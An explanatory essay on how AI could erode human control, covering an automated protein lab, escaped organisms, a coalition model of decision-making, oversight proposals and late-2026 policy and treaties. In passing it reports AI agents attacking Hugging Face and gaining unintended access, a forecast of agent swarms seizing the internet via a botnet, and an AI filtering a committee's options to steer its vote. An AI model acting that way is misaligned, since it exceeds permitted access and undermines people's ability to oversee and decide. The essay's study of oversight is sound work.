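Automated laboratories could remove some of the need for that skill. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots carried out the experiments it proposed. The model used the results of each round to plan the next one. After more than 36,000 experiments, it had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The experiments used cell extracts, which cannot reproduce.

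People chose the goal, still handled the chemicals, and could have stopped the robots at any time. It is less clear how well they could have judged what the system was doing, because nobody can carefully review tens of thousands of mixtures. Even without understanding each experiment, a laboratory can limit the risk by restricting the materials and organisms its robots can use.

### When organisms reproduce on their own

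In 1859 a landowner in south-eastern Australia released about two dozen rabbits to hunt. Within about 50 years rabbits had spread across much of the continent, despite enormous fences. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a virus that kills rabbits, under quarantine on an island. The virus escaped to the mainland before the government had approved its release, and spread across the country within two years. The scientists had chosen the virus's purpose, were watching it closely and had full authority over the trial, but they could not contain it once it had escaped.

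Reproduction is hard to reverse because people have to keep removing organisms in every generation. Suppose each organism leaves *R* surviving offspring and then dies. To shrink the population, people have to remove more than 1 − 1/*R* of every generation, which is more than half if *R* is 2 and more than 90% if *R* is 10. If they destroy 99% of the population once and then stop, a population with an *R* of 10 returns to its original size in two generations.

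Bill Joy saw this danger in technologies that can copy themselves. AI might contribute only the design for an organism. A perfectly obedient AI system would be no safer in this respect, because the organism would keep spreading even if the AI stopped when its owner told it to.

However, an organism that reproduces can still be stopped. *R* falls as food runs out, predators multiply or hosts become immune. Many organisms die out soon after release, and laboratory strains often survive poorly in the wild. Smallpox had spread among humans for many centuries, but people eradicated it by 1980 through vaccination, which required health workers, vaccine factories and cooperation between hostile governments.

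The most extreme warning is about "mirror bacteria", which don't yet exist and would be made from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* against creating them. They feared that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread without the usual limits. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. If they are right about the danger, people have complete control over it now but might have almost none after a release.

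### Whether people could lose control of both

Existing evidence does not show that people are losing control of technical and biological systems together. Software has briefly escaped control, as in the flash crash and the Hugging Face attack, before people or automatic safeguards stopped it. The rabbits and their virus escaped permanently, but AI was not involved. AI has helped design new viruses, but people were in charge of every stage. No AI is known to have designed, built and released an organism on its own.

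The difference between software and organisms could narrow. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Like an organism, such software could spread from any copies people failed to remove. This is a forecast, and the limited damage at Hugging Face does not show that it will come true. Software needs electricity and computers, which people can disconnect, though they would lose whatever else those computers were doing.

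People losing control of both technical and biological systems is most plausible where one depends on the other. During an epidemic, people need laboratories to identify the disease, factories to make vaccines, and power and communications to distribute them. If AI ran all of these and nobody could operate them without it, a technical failure could turn a containable outbreak into a much larger one. People still do most of this work today. As they automated it, they would gradually lose the ability to do it themselves, and might not notice until an outbreak and a technical failure happened at the same time.

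## How the loss could be measured and prevented

A loss of control is easier to correct if people notice it early. But developers test new AI models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, not for their effect on who makes decisions. Alvin Moon, a mathematician at RAND, and Benjamin Boudreaux try to fill this gap in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026).

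### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux's model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. It centers on decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members. They propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether their members are people, AI systems or both.

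Suppose a bank has a five-member committee that sets its lending policy by majority vote. Any three members can settle a question, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three members from five. The table shows who belongs to them as the bank replaces people with AI systems.

| AI members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
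| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first replacement reduces people's ability to decide matters on their own the most. After the second, the three remaining people can still outvote the AI systems, but only if all three agree. After the third, the three AI systems can win any vote without human support, and the two remaining people need an AI system's vote to decide anything. Winning always takes three votes, so a measure of coalition size alone would miss this change.

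Moon and Boudreaux call this route "AI enfranchisement". In a second route, "human disenfranchisement", fewer people decide. If the bank cuts its committee to three people, the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and each has two members instead of three, though all the members are still human.

The third route, agenda control, is harder to detect. Suppose all five members are people, but an AI system reviews ten possible lending policies and sends them only two. The members keep their votes and all ten human coalitions, but they cannot choose any of the other eight policies. If the members all rank the policies in the same order, the system can also steer them to any policy except their last choice by pairing the intended policy with one they rank lower.

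Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition settles every choice. If AI systems make up that coalition, people no longer decide anything. But the number of coalitions means little unless we also know who belongs to them. A five-person committee that acts only unanimously also has a single minimal coalition, the whole committee, yet each member can block any proposal.

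### What a count of coalitions leaves out

Counting coalitions requires a list of everyone who takes part in a decision. That is possible for a committee or a parliament but much harder for a market, where no one votes on wages or the price of land. The count also misses implicit influence, because the bank's coalitions would look the same if it stopped needing its borrowers.

A count also doesn't show how members arrive at their votes. Someone who always approves the software's recommendation is counted as a human member but contributes no judgement of their own. Three copies of the same AI model will probably vote together, so they are more like one member with three votes. But an AI member that faithfully follows its owner's instructions may increase a person's influence.

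Boudreaux suggested simpler warning signs in his interview with RAND: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

A falling override rate could mean that the system has improved or that the staff have stopped reading its recommendations. To find out which, the bank could slip 50 plainly bad recommendations into a month's files and count how many its loan officers catch. Officers who catch 45 are paying attention, unlike those who catch only ten. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting errors in this way, but warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff performance.

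### Requiring people to take part

Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. If at least three of the bank's five committee members must be people, AI systems can never decide alone, but two AI systems can still join one person to outvote the other two people. Requiring a majority of the human members to approve every decision would prevent that.

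These rules take time and add to wage bills, and institutions may comply only on paper. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as US policymakers' increasingly default safeguard for AI in government. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth objects that the EU AI Act requires human oversight of some systems without addressing whether the overseers will have the skill, attention or motivation for it. He is too harsh about skill, because another article of the Act requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Attention is much harder to secure by law, especially from someone who has already approved 200 files that day.

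### Making approval harder

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, thinks software should sometimes slow people down. She told CBS News that "strategic friction" can draw attention to problems people would otherwise overlook, though technology companies usually try to remove all friction.

For example, a loan officer might have to record her own decision before seeing the system's recommendation. She could also choose when, or whether, to see it. Before approving a large loan, she might have to say what evidence would change her mind. Boudreaux already does something similar by setting out his own ideas before he asks a model anything.

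Friction is expensive because it requires more staff. If the bank decides 10,000 applications a day, it needs about 83 officers working eight-hour days to spend four minutes on each, and about 313 to spend 15 minutes. It would probably reserve the slower procedure for large or unusual loans. Customers may not want friction either, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their over-reliance on AI.

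One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engine users evaluate results, whereas agent users have to authorise actions while a complicated plan is already under way. Others expect better-aligned AI to make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet built AI that reliable, and that careless oversight could make AI worse. If developers train a system on the approvals of tired reviewers, they may reward it for confident summaries that are easy to approve, and the next reviewers will check even less.

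That feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility. They base their proposals mostly on research into earlier automation and do not test the whole set on AI agents.

### Keeping human expertise

Paying attention helps only if people can recognise a mistake, and they may lose that skill if they don't use it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that staff regularly do their work without AI, while Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to check whether they could return decisions to people if necessary. A bank could do both by switching off its AI lending system for a day every fortnight.

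Suppose a loan officer handles four applications an hour with AI and one without. If she works without it one day in ten, her total output falls by 7.5%. A bank might accept that reduction as insurance, but it would be tempted to let its competitors pay for training and then hire their staff. A training levy can reduce this problem. British construction companies have paid one to an industry training board since the 1960s, and those that train workers can recover some of the cost.

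Practice can preserve only skills that people already have. If AI eventually balances a power grid in a way that no engineer ever has, switching the AI off for a day will not teach engineers to balance the grid that way.

### Taxes and shared ownership

Other proposals would protect people's incomes. In the earlier example of an economy that produces 1,000 units, people who receive 5% of capital income have 97.5 units in total. Taxing the remaining 902.5 at about 45% and giving them the revenue would raise their share to half. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named tax policy as one of five areas that governments need to rethink because of AI. Anthropic published a policy framework for job displacement alongside the essay.

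High taxes could discourage investment or drive AI companies abroad. The larger objection is that people who live on state payments depend on the state's goodwill. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half because of a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but the state has continued to pay less than the original formula would give.

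Governments could instead give each citizen voting shares. A legislature would find shares harder to take back than a yearly payment, but people could sell them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, which helped managers and investors build up large holdings. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would give people less control over their own property.

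### AI delegates for citizens

People could also use AI to increase their influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, suggests that AI agents could guide citizens through complicated issues, detect attempts to manipulate them, and help them organise against companies or governments that abuse their power. The teachers who own the hypothetical pension fund could have agents that read every shareholder resolution and tell the trustees what each teacher wants.

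If all 200,000 teachers' agents sent the trustees a letter, staff who spent five minutes on each would need more than 16,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. The fund would therefore use AI to summarise the letters, and the AI would control which concerns reached the trustees. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, points out that institutions often treat a well-argued submission as a sign of how much its author knows or cares. Once AI can write such a letter for anyone, officials may misjudge what the public wants even if every letter is genuine.

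The Carnegie Endowment itself objects that citizens cannot hand over the central parts of democracy, such as setting the agenda and making the final choice, without undermining their value. This objection seems to rule out agents that vote for a teacher, but not agents that inform her before she votes. Using agents could also be unfair, because richer people and organisations could afford more capable ones.

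### Slowing AI development

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote it in September, after AI had begun to help build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

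Even a successful delay would postpone AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a year's delay might mean many deaths. Critics also distrust the people who would decide how fast AI develops. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unrestrained competition is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A limit designed by the leading companies could protect their lead.

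Slower development would also do little by itself to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a bank, for example, could keep replacing loan officers with the AI systems it already had. Slowing down would help mainly by giving people time to introduce other protections.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had earlier proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause related work whenever one model failed. A gradual loss of human influence would not trigger such a pause, since a model can replace people without being able to build a weapon.

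### What governments and companies had adopted by late 2026

Most existing measures deal with accidents, misuse or harm to individuals, though some laws also keep particular decisions in human hands.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Bearing on human agency |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Binding since 2018 | Limits fully automated decisions about individuals |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but most duties for high-risk uses not yet in effect | Requires human oversight of certain uses |
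| California law on health insurance | Binding since 2025 | Reserves some decisions for doctors and other clinicians |
| Illinois law on therapy | Binding since 2025 | Reserves treatment decisions for licensed professionals |
| California law on advanced AI | Binding since 2026 | Little: covers catastrophic accidents and misuse |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Little: covers security, dangerous capabilities and models that exceed their permissions |
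| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Voluntary | Little beyond the companies themselves |

The EU's data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to have computers alone make decisions that seriously affect them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. This makes it harder for a bank to avoid the law by having someone approve every score. But the right belongs to individual borrowers and doesn't protect loan officers' jobs.

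In California, health insurers can use AI to review claims, but a doctor or another qualified professional must make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Illinois forbids AI to make therapeutic decisions, though therapists can use it for administrative work. These laws come closest to the participation thresholds that Moon and Boudreaux recommend. But each covers only a narrow range of decisions, so people could keep making all of those decisions and still lose influence over the economy.

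Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues find that the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST focus mostly on particular uses of AI and harms to individuals. All three offer few ways to assess the combined effect of many individually acceptable uses on institutions.

In August 2026 the White House met AI companies to discuss rules for the most advanced models, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials had not made the rules public. President Trump and six AI companies then signed a public accord on 29 September, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an external auditor or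 evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. The accord does not provide for a common auditor or testing method.

The accord should help prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack, because it asks companies to stop their models from gaining unintended access to other systems. But a reliable lending system could pass every check and still replace all of a bank's loan officers.

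Amodei's September essay produced one immediate commitment. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access its employees have, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could check how much of Anthropic's research its models lead, a figure that currently depends on ratings by those same models. But they would not see who makes decisions at the companies that buy AI.

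The other two steps in Amodei's plan need wider agreement. AI companies in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Amodei presents these principles as a minimum. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that the company's effort to stay ahead encourages others to race.

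### When keeping people in charge is a disadvantage

All these remedies are harder for one company to adopt alone, because competitors that automate can charge less. How much harder depends on the price difference. If human review adds $150 to the cost of a $50,000 loan, some borrowers may pay it, but a bank that charges thousands more will lose most of its customers. If every lender has to provide the same review, borrowers still pay for it, but no bank loses business to a rival that skips it.

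Employers have sometimes asked for common rules for this reason. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours because competition prevented them from agreeing on limits themselves. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries the following year.

Bank regulation provides a more recent example. In the 1980s American and British regulators wanted banks to hold more capital to cover possible losses, but their banks feared that Japanese competitors, which held less, would undercut them. In 1988 the main financial powers agreed in Basel on a common minimum of 8% of assets, adjusted for risk. This reduced the disadvantage of holding more capital. However, banks learned to make their assets look safer than they were, and many had too little capital when the 2008 financial crisis came.

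The Montreal Protocol of 1987 made it less profitable for countries to stay outside the agreement. Governments that joined promised to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries that did not join. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Manufacturers had also developed substitutes for many of the chemicals, which made compliance cheaper.

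In each case inspectors had something definite to check, such as working hours, capital or the production of a chemical. Human influence has no comparable unit. An inspector can confirm that a person signed a loan decision, but can't easily tell whether that person used any judgement. Planting errors for reviewers to catch, recording the time they spend on each file and regularly testing them without AI could make a common rule easier to enforce, though banks would try to game those measures as they did the capital rules.

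States face a harder version of the problem because no government can impose a rule on all of them. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can keep meaningful agency alongside AI only if rival powers maintain enough stability to build the institutions that agency requires.

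The first reactions to Amodei's plan were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. China had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted to restrict its access to advanced chips so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

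Rivals have reached a narrower agreement. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, but neither country gives up much by complying, because a government has little to gain from handing that decision to software and much to fear from a mistake. Governments have far more to gain from automating factories, tax offices and drones. To limit that automation, they would probably need an agreement that penalised countries for staying out, as the Montreal Protocol did.
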